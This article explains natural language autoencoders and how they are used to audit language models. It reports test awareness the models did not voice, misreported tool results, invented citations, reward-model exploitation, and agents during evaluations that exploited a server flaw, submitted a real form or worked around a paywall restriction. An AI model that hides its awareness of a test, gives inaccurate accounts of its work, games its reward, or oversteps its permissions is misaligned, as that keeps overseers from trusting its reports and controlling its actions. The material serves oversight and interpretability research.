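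The developers disagree about what this means. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass the test. According to Henry, Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Under both accounts, misbehaviour would rise as the model's suspicion weakens, so the experiment can't show which is right. Either way, the original 0% was not a safe estimate of misbehaviour in situations the model takes to be real. Neither is the 8%, which is the worst result from several settings on an altered model. It is still lower than the previous model's rate of about 11%.

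### How a natural language autoencoder works

The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 already suspected that it could recognise tests. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can help find things nobody suspects, because it describes a model's activations in ordinary language without needing a specific question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method and its use on Claude Opus 4.6 before that model's release.

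An NLA consists of two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The activation verbalizer receives the activations h for one token, in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The activation reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover h.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

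L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, writing several descriptions of the same activations and earning more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / L₀

L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activations. If L₀ is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

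This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and some early attempts produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both modules on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point in a text. They also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point. They checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

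### What the audit found

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in five such conversations and found the same pattern each time, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. They suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples in the training data, where engineers can fix them.

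In a second case, which concerned misreported work, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool log would have revealed this omission, but not the reason for it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. As a check, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal features affect an output, and these also showed an early answer that outweighed the tool's result.

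The audit also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It declined, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

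To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had an LLM grade the NLA's description of each for signs of test awareness. One description with such signs was enough to flag the transcript. This flagged 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive coding, where the model never said it suspected a test, and 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% on conversations from claude.ai users who had allowed training on their data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

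### How the researchers checked the findings

No one can directly observe whether a model takes a situation for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. It was higher on most evaluations than on real traffic. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for each one, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the LLM grader on 97% of them.

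These checks support comparisons between tests, but not the percentages themselves. Each transcript has 50 chances to be wrongly flagged, so small error rates add up. If the NLA and its grader wrongly flag one description in 1,000, and the errors are independent, they will flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts with no test awareness. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic may have caused false positives. The method can also undercount. In the blackmail test it flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that simply read the model's text, probably because the 50 random tokens missed the short passages where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

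A separate experiment tested whether an LLM auditor could find a motive that researchers had given a model. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that, without the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools. The NLA helped, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. When the auditor could search the early training data, which included documents describing the flaws, text search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

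### How far to trust the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain false statements about the text the model has just read. In a test with a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, the NLA's description included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of false claims "substantial" and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes in the descriptions and try to confirm what they find by other means.

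Anyone with the transcript can catch an invented quotation, but the same system also makes claims about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. The reliability figures cover only claims about the text, so they don't establish how often a claim like "the model is trying to avoid detection" would be true.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims. In the researchers' tests, deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines how a false phrase can even help the reconstructor. For example, if a text is about Korean court records, a description that names the wrong chronicle still points towards the right activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system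 whose descriptions identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The paper also argues that imperfect descriptions can help a monitor choose between competing accounts of what a model did, as long as the claims that distinguish those accounts are true.

Later studies disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during standard training, and limited the increase by having descriptions predict a range of activations instead of a single point. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that an LLM judge could verify and a penalty for those it could refute. Fifty extra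 training steps with this reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but using it throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, which is an easy way to avoid errors.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested NLAs on tasks closer to an operator's. In one, they gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a broken tool for looking up a fact or a citation, and kept the runs in which it invented a result without disclosing that. At the invented passages, some NLA descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the activations distinguish an invention from a real result. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

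NLAs did less well at identifying causes. None of the improvements to the method raised the score on another test, which involved determining whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, predicted the effect of prompt changes no better than reading the transcript did.

### Too slow for live traffic

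An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so covering a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit for a single transcript. When training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Averaging the activations over a window reduces the number of descriptions needed. With windows of 64 tokens, the same transcript needs 157 descriptions, or about 78,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging worked well for detecting fabrication, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. Wider windows worked better until they extended beyond the passage. But a secret word that showed up mostly at the start of an answer became harder to recover as the windows grew. Google's probes had the same averaging problem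 with short attacks in long prompts.

An operator that hosts an open model could therefore run an NLA on a few transcripts that a probe or a customer has already flagged. Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models.

### Release evaluation and monitoring compared

| | Release evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Situations that testers think of, including dangerous ones that are rare in use | Whatever users do, but only the properties the operator measures |
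| Cost | Paid once per version, so slow methods are affordable | Paid on every answer the operator checks |
| Access to truth | Good, because testers can choose questions with known answers or rig a tool | Poor, except through outside checks and later outcomes |
| Time to detection | Before any user is affected, if a test covers the fault | About three days for GPT-4o, and at least three weeks for Claude's routing fault |
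| Awareness of being tested | Can make results look better than behaviour in use | Rarely a problem on ordinary traffic, as far as NLAs can measure it |

The GPT-4o problem was detected sooner than the routing fault because the update changed one model's behaviour for everybody on a known date. The routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, and two other faults with different symptoms appeared before anyone had found it. Operators who record the model version, server and software version for each answer can at least compare groups of answers when complaints arrive. They also need scores from before the fault, the kind of baseline that participants in NIST's workshops said was missing.

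Tests built from real traffic have some of the advantages of both practices. For example, when OpenAI replayed past Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra, it used real requests without risk to real systems. But these tests can't include requests that nobody has made yet, and users' past reactions don't show how they would respond to the new model.

Tests can also cause incidents when agents have access to real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but they happened during evaluations and the company's own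 use, so developers need to monitor their evaluations as well as their products.

### Why two laboratories changed their research priorities

Interpretability researchers had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and expected practical uses to follow. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up this goal to work on problems where it could measure its progress. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they judged by how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. These scores improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned more from practical tasks. The team had predicted that SAE probes would cope better with unfamiliar data, and these tasks showed that the prediction was mostly wrong.

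The team now starts each project from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. Its main example was the audit of Sonnet 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that simple steering worked better there than more complex methods.

One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have asked Newton to explain in advance what mechanics would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious goal could succeed with more time, and it still accepts exploratory work, as long as researchers eventually test their insights on a task.

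Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. It now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wants most of the work to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The other reason is a run of incidents, including attacks on real computer systems, after which investigators had to work out why the model had acted as it did.

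DeepMind's lesson about sparse autoencoders also applies to NLAs, because both learn by reconstructing activations. When Bazzani and Mossing tracked their NLAs during training, every test score rose for the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and at identifying a book's period. A developer who chose the version with the best reconstruction could therefore get a worse tool for audits.
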